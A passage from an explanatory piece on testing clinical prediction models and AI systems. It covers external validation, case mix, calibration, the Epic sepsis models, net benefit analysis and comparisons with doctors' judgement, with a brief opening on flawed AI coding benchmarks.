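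OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space while the hidden test expected two. The best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that rise is hard to interpret because some tests reject correct work and others accept incomplete work. OpenAI uses such results in decisions about deployment and safety, so a bad benchmark could distort those decisions.

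OpenAI's remedy is to have experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions. A hospital has an advantage because its recent records have never been on the internet. Published case reports and public patient databases are much weaker tests of a language model because they may have been in its training data.

### Models with no single intended use

Developers of general-purpose models can object that all this assumes a system built for one job. One model may summarise records, draft letters and answer questions about drug doses. It has no single population or outcome, and nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of it.

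That is true of the model, but not of the clinic that connects the model to its referral letters. Moons and colleagues separate a model's quality from its applicability, meaning how well its data, inputs and outcome match the assessor's intended use. A model can be sound for its developer's purpose but unsuitable for the assessor's. On this view, each use of the model needs to be validated, and whoever deploys the model is responsible for stating that use.

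Uses are worth testing separately because a system that summarises records well may still fail to spot a dangerous mole described in a letter. The harms also differ. An awkward sentence in a draft takes a minute to fix, while a missed melanoma can be fatal, so the two uses need different decision thresholds and pass marks.

The drawback of validating each use separately is the amount of data and expert time it takes. Cowley and colleagues recommend at least 100 cases of the outcome for an external validation, and preferably 200. If 2% of the referred patients have cancer, getting 100 cases takes about 5,000 patients for this one use. Ten uses with equally rare outcomes would take 50,000, and a new model version might require repeating the work. Someone also has to judge the outcomes. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, more than 5,000 reviews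 in all, and serious flaws still got through.

No hospital will do this for every use, and it does not have to. It can reserve full validation for uses where a mistake could injure someone, and check letter-drafting more lightly. It can also limit what the system accepts, so that a tool for sorting referrals does not answer questions about doses. An open chat window is the hardest case. The hospital can collect a sample of the questions its staff ask and test the most common and most dangerous kinds, but it should tell staff that the rest are untested.

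General tests are still useful. A model that misreads laboratory values is unfit for every use that depends on them, and a quick test can rule it out before anyone enrols 5,000 patients. General tests can also help a hospital choose between models or detect that a new version has got worse at something basic. They cannot measure the sensitivity or calibration of a referral system at a particular clinic. A model with an excellent general score is roughly like a decision rule that has been derived but not validated. It is worth testing on the clinic's own patients, but clinicians should not rely on it yet.

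## Testing on people and places the developers did not use

In an external validation, the testers enter each new patient's findings into the unchanged model, record its prediction and compare it with what happened to the patient.

How much a validation can reveal depends on how the new patients differ from those used to develop the model. A temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospital. It can expose overfitting and, if enough years have passed, the effect of new treatments or an ageing population. A geographical validation uses patients from other hospitals, where doctors may order different tests and use different machines. A domain validation tests the model on another kind of patient or in another setting. For example, a model developed in a specialist hospital might be tested with family doctors' patients, in whom the same symptom may point to a different illness.

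A temporal validation can miss a fault that a geographical one would catch. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on images its developers had randomly set aside. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched hospital details such as the scanner and the priority of the order. The network had apparently learned which hospital details went with fractures. Later patients at the same sites would have been scanned on the same machines, so a temporal validation would probably have missed the problem.

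### Choices in designing the test

The test data should resemble data from the place where people will use the model. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024), Riley, Archer and colleagues observe that most validations use whatever data are convenient. UK Biobank, a large British research database, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on it cannot show how a model performs in younger or older people. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model built on rough measurements may do worse on careful ones, so testing on cleaner data than the clinic can collect is no advantage.

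Who runs the test also matters, because developers have a reputation at stake. Wessler and colleagues found that, in published validations of the Tufts registry's cardiovascular models, discrimination fell by about 10 percentage points less when the test appeared in the article that introduced the model than when unconnected researchers ran it. Other differences between the studies may explain part of this gap. After adjustment for them, it shrank and was no longer statistically significant, according to the Tufts team's report to its funder, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*.

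A model's developers may still be involved when its validation is published in a separate article. In *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014) looked at 45 articles that only tested existing models, and 18 of them shared an author with the article that had introduced the model.

Many validation studies have fewer than the usual minimum of 100 to 200 cases of the outcome. The median validation in the Tufts review had 861 patients and 68 cases. With those numbers, an AUC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.80, so the model could be mediocre or good.

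Newer methods replace the fixed number with a calculation. Researchers decide how precisely they need to know each performance measure, then work out how many patients that takes. For example, with 100 cases of a rare outcome, the ratio of observed to predicted cases is uncertain by about 20% either way. Reducing the uncertainty to 10% takes almost 400 cases.

Riley and colleagues ask researchers to report discrimination, calibration and overall fit, both for the whole group and ideally for key subgroups such as ethnic groups. They want calibration shown as a plot of predicted against observed risk over the whole range, because a model can be right on average but wrong for the lowest and highest risks. In the 2014 review by Collins and colleagues, 67% of articles did not report calibration. About half of the validations in the Tufts review did, but the most common method was a statistical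 test that gives only a P value. That value depends heavily on the number of patients and gives a clinician almost no information about how far off the predictions are.

### How much discrimination models lose

Wessler and colleagues analysed 1,846 published validations and found a median AUC of 0.73 on new patients. The median loss was 11% of the AUC above 0.5, which would lower an AUC of 0.77 to 0.74. For the ten most studied conditions, clinicians also judged how closely the new patients resembled the original ones.

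| New patients compared with the original ones | Share of validations | Median AUC | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related: a later or geographically separate part of the same data set | 7% | 0.78 | 4% |
| Related: a different data set with no clinically important differences | 51% | 0.75 | 9% |
| Distantly related: a clinically important difference in patients, setting or treatment | 42% | 0.70 | 17% |

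A developer who tests on next year's patients from the same hospitals should therefore expect a flattering result. The important differences between groups of patients can be hard to see. A model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack may work in the emergency department but do badly among patients admitted to a ward, because many of the deaths happen in the first day or two. The Tufts report describes a model built on heart attack patients who all received clot-dissolving drugs. Its AUC fell by 24% in a trial where fewer than half the patients had received them and some had enrolled after leaving hospital.

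Results also varied widely around the medians. The heart surgery score with 94 validations, a version of EuroSCORE, had AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90. Some of this range must be due to chance, since many validations are small. Still, someone who had read only one of those 94 studies could have concluded that the score was useless or excellent, depending on which one it was.

### Case mix

A model's AUC can fall even if all its predicted risks remain correct. Suppose a model sorts patients at a general hospital into three groups, and the predicted risk in each group exactly matches the observed frequency. Family doctors refer only patients from the two higher-risk groups to a specialist clinic that uses the same model.

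| Predicted and observed risk | General hospital | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 patients, 10 with the condition | None |
| 10% | 300 patients, 30 with the condition | 300 patients, 30 with the condition |
| 30% | 200 patients, 60 with the condition | 200 patients, 60 with the condition |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Calibration is perfect in both places. The AUC is lower at the clinic because the low-risk patients, who were the easiest to tell apart from the sick ones, never get there. A narrower case mix (the range and kinds of patients in a group) makes it harder for any model to rank patients by risk.

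Statisticians can calculate the AUC a model would have in a new group if all its predicted risks there were correct. This figure, the model-based C statistic, depends only on how spread out the predictions are. At the clinic it is 0.66. If the clinic measured an AUC of 0.60, case mix would explain the fall from 0.79 to 0.66, and wrong predictions or chance would explain the remaining 0.06.

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) used this method on a large scale in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. They started with 674 models from the Tufts registry and looked for public clinical trial data to test them on. They could match only 104 models to a trial, mostly because the trials had not recorded the necessary findings. They performed 158 new validations of these models, all independent of the developers.

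The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the trials, and case mix alone would have lowered it to 0.68. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to narrower case mix and half to the models. Their medians suggest that case mix explains nearer two-thirds, but these come from partly different sets of validations. Van Calster and colleagues cite the same study for a share of one third. They seem to have counted the fall from 0.68 to 0.64 as case mix, although that is the part case mix does not explain. The split varied by condition. For patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and case mix alone would have lowered it to 0.71, so the models accounted for little of the loss.

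In these tests the models lost a median of 49% of their discrimination, compared with 11% in the published validations. About half of the 49% loss arose because trials admit a narrow range of patients, but the remaining half is still about twice the whole loss in the published validations. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a validation that went well. The trials were old and the models dated from 2015 or earlier, so newer models might do better on current patients.

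A hospital should not dismiss a low AUC just because case mix, rather than a flaw in the model, explains it. The model still separates that hospital's patients poorly.

### Calibration in the new validations

Gulati and colleagues summarized calibration with the calibration slope. To find it, researchers convert each predicted risk to log odds and fit a line relating the log odds to the new patients' outcomes. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1, which is typical of overfitting, means the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

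The median slope was 0.64, with 0.77 where the trial patients resembled the original ones and 0.59 where they differed in some important way. If a model with a slope of 0.64 is right about patients with a 10% risk, a patient to whom it gives a 40% risk really has a risk of about 26%, and one to whom it gives 2% has a risk of about 3.6%. A doctor who tells the first patient "40%" is badly overstating their risk, even if the model ranks patients well.

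The average error was about half the average risk. Errors this large can make using a model worse than using no model at some decision thresholds, though recalibrating the model on local data removes much of the error.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's first sepsis model was a regression formula with fixed weights, and it recalculated each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before a large independent test appeared.

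Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran that test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight of the 6,971 flagged stays involved sepsis, and in most of those sepsis cases doctors had already given timely antibiotics. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. Epic, the model's developer, disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

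The result from one hospital system could have been an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers several Epic models. For this one, it pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Two of the studies came from Michigan and the third covered a network of nine hospitals, so the evidence is less varied than the number of patients suggests. But all eleven separate results fell below Epic's range.

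| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC from outside tests | Range across outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.83 is the confidence interval; single results 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

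Outside tests can confirm a developer's figures, as they did on average for the deterioration model. Differences in case mix may partly explain some of the other gaps. The end-of-life model, for example, did best in a test on older adults in general, while its other two tests included only cancer patients.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why the sepsis model performed worse than Epic reported. One is that Epic and its testers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals that read Epic's figure of "0.76 to 0.83" could easily have assumed it referred to the sepsis their doctors treat.

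A test's result also depends on when an alert must come to count as a success. Because antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, an alert may come only after the doctor has started treatment, and a test may still count it as a success. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's sensitivity in two emergency departments in Houston. It was 14.7% when only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert counted, and 41.5% when an alert at any time during the stay counted. Half of the successful alerts in the second count came after the sepsis had begun.

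Patients also differed between hospitals. In the network of nine, the two hospitals where 12% of stays involved sepsis had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the least sepsis both had 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that the mostly Hispanic and Black population in Houston contributed to the poor result there, but did not report accuracy by ethnic group.

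These explanations can all be true at once, and the studies do not show how much each contributed. A hospital did not need to know that to make its decision, because testing the model on its own patients, with its own definition of sepsis, would have shown whether the model worked there.

Even then it would have had to decide which scores to count. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version. But in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis and 0.62 when they used every score.

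### Why no model is simply "validated"

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns against the common practice of treating "validated" as a permanent property of a model, or even as approval for use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients vary between places, measurements vary, and both change over time.

In a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, 26% of women with an ovarian tumour had a malignant one at cancer centres, compared with 10% at other hospitals, and every model had a higher AUC at the cancer centres. Measurements can vary too. When 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether women with an ovarian tumour were taking hormones, the share recorded as taking them ranged from about 0% to 20%, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others and partly because they disagreed about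 what counted as taking hormones. A model that uses this answer would receive different inputs for the same woman depending on who examined her.

EuroSCORE's predictions became less accurate over time. In Britain and Ireland, the share of patients who died in hospital after heart surgery fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average risk that the score predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, showed no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

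Because no result carries over with certainty, Van Calster and colleagues want more validation. They want it spread over many places, with the variation between places as one of the main results.

The useful statistic for this is a 95% prediction interval, which gives the range in which the result at a new hospital will probably fall. A confidence interval around a pooled AUC gives the uncertainty about the average across hospitals, and it can be narrow even when hospitals differ greatly. Researchers tested one model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65 on average, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. Deaths at a new hospital could be anywhere from about a quarter of the number predicted to nearly twice that number.

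A hospital can use that interval to decide how much local testing to do. If accuracy at the bad end would still be acceptable, the hospital has good grounds to go ahead with a modest local check. If the bad end would be dangerous, as it would be here, a good average does not justify skipping a full local test. Van Calster and colleagues call it reassuring when results from dozens of varied and recent sites are all good and close together, though still no guarantee for the next site. Their argument also qualifies the third level of the five-level scale, because clinicians can trust only a range of accuracy after broad validation.

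### Testing an AI system at several sites

Suppose the company behind the skin clinic's referral system reports an AUC of 0.90 from its partner clinics, and a group of hospitals wants to know whether to believe it. The hospitals should have someone outside the company run the test and agree beforehand to publish the result, whatever it is. The company gives the testers access to the frozen version. The testers do not share the letters and diagnoses with the company, so it cannot tune its system to them.

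The testers should include one clinic that resembles the company's partners. If the system fails there, the original result was probably overfitted, and there is little point in going further. The other clinics should differ from the partners in ways that could plausibly make the system fail. One might receive photographs from old phones, and another might serve many patients with dark skin. Clinics can also have very different case mixes, because family doctors refer almost every mole in some areas and only the suspicious ones in others.

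Every clinic needs to use the same definition of the outcome, and the system should be given each letter as it stood on arrival. The system should also give a numerical risk for each patient, because if it gives only "urgent" or "routine", nobody can check its calibration or tell whether a different cut-off would suit a particular clinic better. A language model may give different answers for the same letter, so the testers should run a sample of letters several times and report how often the patient moves between the urgent and routine lists.

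Testers should report the results separately for each clinic and for important groups of patients, with the number of cancers beside each figure. Those numbers will often be small. Among the 5,000 referrals that yield 100 cancers, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients will have only about ten. Even if the system flags all ten, its true miss rate in that group could still be one in four. Testers can get a firmer figure by combining the group's results across clinics, provided they also check that the clinics agree reasonably well.

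Each hospital then needs its own test before it uses the system. This matters more for AI software than for a printed score, because the connection to the hospital's records is part of the system. If that connection drops photographs or cuts long letters short, good results from elsewhere no longer apply.

A small clinic with 1,000 referrals a year sees about 20 cancers a year, so it would have to wait five years for 100 cases. But it can run the system on referral letters from the past five years, for which it already knows the diagnoses, and finish within days. If it has only one year of letters, it can at least detect a gross failure. A system that catches 95% of cancers would miss five or more out of 20 only about once in 400 such tests, so a clinic that sees this many misses should not switch the system on.

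## Working out whether an accurate system is worth acting on

A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients knows how accurate the model is there. The hospital still has to decide whether anyone should act on the predictions, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how well the staff manage without the model.

### A high AUC with many false alerts

Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, after the first had performed poorly in outside tests. The new model combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, organizations with 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four American health systems that had each tuned the model. To compare the sites, the researchers set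 each one's alert cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

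These are good AUCs, yet at every site at least 74% of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The cut-offs differ so much that no hospital could safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

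In 10,000 visits at Michigan, 410 patients develop sepsis. The alert flags 246 of them and misses 164, and also flags about 1,630 patients without sepsis. Even these figures somewhat overstate the alert's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients whose sepsis began in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

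### Net benefit

Whether 246 true alerts are worth 1,630 false ones depends on what staff do when they get an alert. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the condition and *H* the harm of acting on one who does not. For a patient whose risk is *p*, the expected benefit of acting is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. The decision threshold is the value of *p* at which these are equal, which means *H*/*B* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Anyone who chooses a threshold is therefore also judging how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. At a threshold of 10%, one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. At 5% the number is 19, and at 30% it is 2.3.

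Net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of result on one scale. If *TP* is the number of true alerts, *FP* the number of false ones and *n* the number of patients, then:

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of the Michigan alerts is 0.0246 − 0.163 × 1/9, or about +0.0065. This is equivalent to 65 true alerts per 10,000 visits with no false ones. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit is 0.0246 − 0.163 × 1/4, or about −0.016, so the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off.

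A model also has to have a higher net benefit than acting on everyone. The table compares the two, with the alert's cut-off kept at 14. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero.

| Decision threshold | Net benefit of acting on alerts | Net benefit of acting on everyone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.023 | +0.031 | Act on everyone |
| 5% | +0.016 | −0.009 | Act on alerts |
| 10% | +0.0065 | −0.066 | Act on alerts |
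| 20% | −0.016 | −0.199 | Act on no one |

Acting on alerts is better than acting on no one only if the positive predictive value, here 13%, is above the threshold. It is better than acting on everyone only if the share of unflagged patients who have the condition is below the threshold. At Michigan that share is 164 out of about 8,120, or 2%. So these alerts are worth having for a response whose threshold is between 2% and 13%.

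To use invented figures, a quick check by a nurse, which does little harm, might have a threshold of 3%, which is inside that range. Starting strong antibiotics might have a threshold of 20%, which is outside it. The same alert can therefore justify checking a patient without justifying treatment.

Positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged. If it is 13% and the threshold is 10%, the alert does more good than harm overall. But some patients who barely reached the cut-off may have a risk of only 4%, and acting on their alerts does more harm than good. A hospital should therefore also check the risk of patients just above the cut-off, and raise the cut-off if that risk is below the threshold.

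Doctors rarely agree on one threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds. They suggest labelling the thresholds "preference", because each one expresses how someone weighs a miss against a false alarm. They would recommend a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. Some preferences rule out using any model. In a 1998 survey cited in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, 52% of emergency physicians would use a rule only if its sensitivity was 100%. Taken literally, that means a threshold of zero, where no number of needless scans is too many and the only consistent policy is to scan everyone.

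### Counting alerts instead of patients

The Michigan calculation counts each patient once, but the sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A patient may set off many alerts, and each one can interrupt somebody.

Tuttle and colleagues measured the difference at three hospitals near Boston, using an untuned version of the model and a cut-off of 25. Counting by patient, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether the patient had recently reached the cut-off and whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, a positive predictive value of about 4%. If every alert triggers the same response, that response has to be worthwhile at a 4% risk of sepsis.

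The number of alerts staff must check to find one true case depends on how soon after the alert sepsis must develop to count. In the four-system study, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any time during the stay. The second range is the right one for a decision such as putting a patient on a watch list, but it greatly overstates how useful the alerts are for deciding what to do in the next few hours.

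Hospitals often silence further alerts for some hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate, and it may do harm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suspect that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, which silences the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should therefore test the model with the silencing switched on.

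### How often prediction models beat simple policies

Few validation studies report net benefit. The Tufts team calculated it when validating models on clinical trial data, and compared each model with the better of two default policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Gulati and colleagues report that 91% of the models did worse than a default policy at some threshold between half and twice the average risk. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the team's report to its funder, covers three thresholds in that range. The model was at least as good as the default at all three in only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%).

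The threshold made a large difference. The totals below are the sums of the report's separate figures for heart attack and unstable angina, heart failure, and the general population.

| Decision threshold | Better default policy | Evaluations in which the model did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average risk | Treat everyone | 72 of 132 (55%) |
| The average risk | Both equally good | 10 of 132 (8%) |
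| Twice the average risk | Treat no one | 58 of 132 (44%) |

Suppose the average risk is 10% and a treatment is worth giving to anyone whose risk is above 5%. Treating everyone is already a good policy, and a model can improve on it only by identifying patients below 5%. If its predictions are too extreme, as most were in these tests, some of the patients it predicts to have a 4% risk actually have a 5.6% risk and miss a treatment they should have had. If the treatment is worth giving only above 10%, neither treating everyone nor treating no one is a good policy, so even a mediocre model helps.

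American guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 7.5% according to a standard set of equations. The equations overestimated risk in several populations, so doctors who followed the guidelines may have treated many people whose actual risk was below 7.5%.

The 17% figure is somewhat harsh, because a hospital needs a model to work only at the threshold for its own decision, and the Tufts team chose its three thresholds without any particular treatment in mind. The trials' narrow case mix also made it harder for the models to perform well. The team calculated "harm" and did not observe patients being harmed because a doctor had used one of these models.

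When the Tufts team recalibrated each model by shifting its predictions up or down to match the average risk in the new patients, the share of evaluations with no harm at any of the three thresholds rose from 17% to 40%. Also correcting the spread of the predictions raised it to 66%. Refitting all the weights brought no further gain. A hospital with enough local data should recalibrate a model before giving up on it. For hospitals without enough data, the team advises using models of ordinary quality only for decisions whose threshold is close to the average risk.

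### Comparison with unaided judgement

A model is useful only if it improves on the decisions doctors already make about which patients to worry about. The results of treating everyone or treating no one are easy to calculate, but doctors seldom do either. The first Epic sepsis model largely failed to improve on doctors' decisions, since most of the patients it correctly flagged were already getting antibiotics.

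The second model did better. The four-system study counted only the scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which it treated as the moment they recognized sepsis. The AUC barely fell, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 hours before that order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the clinicians were already receiving the model's alerts. Some of their orders may have been responses to them, and nobody knows when the clinicians would have acted without them. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having had it, even though they are the patients an alert could help most.

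Researchers can measure physicians' judgement directly. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), 59 emergency physicians assessed 2,484 critically ill patients 15 minutes after each arrived, and rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learning model using the data available at that time and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores. The physicians had an advantage, because the outcome was a discharge diagnosis of sepsis, which a doctor's early suspicion can influence. The study also covered only one hospital and did not include Epic's model. Still, a hospital that compared the machine-learning model only with the standard scores would have thought it a clear improvement, without learning that its own doctors predicted sepsis better.

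Researchers seldom compare a decision aid with the physician's own judgement. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017) describes a review by Schriger, Elder and Cooper of 18 years of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They found 131 prospective studies of tests or rules meant to help with a decision, and only 15 (11%) made this comparison. They found six more comparisons in other publications. The aid was better than the physician's judgement in two of the 21.

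Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 46 comparisons between rules and clinicians from 31 studies. The rule missed a similar share of cases to the clinicians in 36 comparisons, a smaller share in two and a larger share in eight. In nine of the 36, the rule also cleared more patients. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients in the same comparison. Most of the studies had serious weaknesses, some of which probably favoured the rules, because researchers who applied a rule afterwards may have known the diagnosis.

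Sanders and colleagues think rules and clinicians differ mainly in the threshold they use. One of their studies followed 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study included the PERC rule, a checklist that clears a patient only if none of its items apply.

| Per 1,000 patients, 69 of them with an embolism | Clinicians, flagging a risk of 15% or more | PERC rule |
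|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 49 | 66 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 3 |
| False flags | 289 | 698 |

The rule finds 17 more embolisms than the clinicians but also raises about 410 more false flags, or 24 for each extra case. That is worthwhile only if the threshold for further tests is a probability of embolism below 4%. The rule has higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the clinicians, so if a study reported only one of these measures, the choice of measure would determine which looked better.

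Models and clinicians again do about equally well at predicting a patient's future. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found a median AUC of 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. Models did better in 31 of the 124 comparisons, clinicians did better in 35, and the other 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration, but 39 of the review's 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

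The evidence favouring scoring tools over clinicians is strongest in surgery. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that the tools generally outperformed surgeons. In all nine studies of deaths after surgery, at least one tool ranked patients by risk better than the surgeons did. This result is weaker than it sounds, because one study tried a large number of tools and another built its tool from the same patients. Surgeons ranked patients well but usually overestimated the risk of death. Tools that included the surgeon's own estimate performed best.

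Doctors' judgement often draws on information that a model lacks, while the model is often better at turning information into a number, so combining the two is promising. A developer who hasn't compared a model with doctors can't assume the result would have been favourable. Most of this evidence concerns short scores, and an AI system that reads the whole record may well do better against doctors. Some developers do make the comparison. In *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, 40 of 56 studies of cancer models compared the model with clinicians, though the review had selected studies that assessed clinical usefulness.

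Comparing the system with whoever normally sorts the referral letters adds little work to a test at the skin clinic. That person sorts the test letters too, without seeing the system's answers, and the clinic calculates the net benefit of each set of decisions.

### Setting the threshold for an AI system

To set the threshold for that calculation, the clinic should ask its dermatologists and patients to compare two errors. If the system puts a patient with cancer on the routine list, treatment starts weeks late. If it puts a healthy patient on the urgent list, someone else loses an early appointment. Suppose the dermatologists and patients agree that one delayed cancer is as bad as 49 wasted urgent appointments. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 49), or 2%.

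Rounding this to 5% would be a mistake, because it would mean that only 19 wasted appointments were as bad as one delayed cancer. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that such memorable thresholds can expose patients to extra risk.

If about 2% of referred patients have cancer, the threshold equals the average risk. In the Tufts evaluations, even mediocre models usually helped at that point. If the clinic later wants the system to reject referrals by itself, and decides that rejecting a patient with cancer is as bad as 999 unnecessary appointments, the threshold drops to 0.1%, a twentieth of the average risk. The default policy is now to see everyone, and the system improves on it only if fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients it rejects have cancer. To be 95% confident of that, the clinic would need to follow about 3,000 patients whom the system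 would have rejected and find no cancer in any of them. The same model, with the same AUC, can therefore be well worth using to sort referrals but not nearly good enough to reject them.

The threshold also depends on what people may do with a prediction, whatever its developers intended. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients with brain injuries or other neurological illness. The model appeared to have a positive net benefit, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high-risk survived. A false prediction of death may be acceptable if it leads to an extra examination, but if it leads doctors to withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears to have been right. The paper therefore warns against using the threshold to limit treatment.

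### Where a single number misleads

Net benefit is an average over all patients, so it can hide large differences between them. At the cut-off of 25, the sepsis alert in Tuttle and colleagues' study caught 67% of cases in patients over 69, but it also flagged almost a third of patients that age without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of cases, although the 35% is imprecise because it rests on 54 cases. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would not know that older patients get most of the false alerts and that the model misses most sepsis in young adults.

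Rare, catastrophic errors are harder to account for. Many AI systems can go wrong in more than two ways. Software that summarizes referral letters might leave out a detail, which staff could recover with a phone call, or copy in another patient's biopsy result, which could lead to needless surgery. The clinic can in principle extend net benefit to cover this by giving each kind of error its own weight, but the result may depend almost entirely on an error that never occurs in the test.

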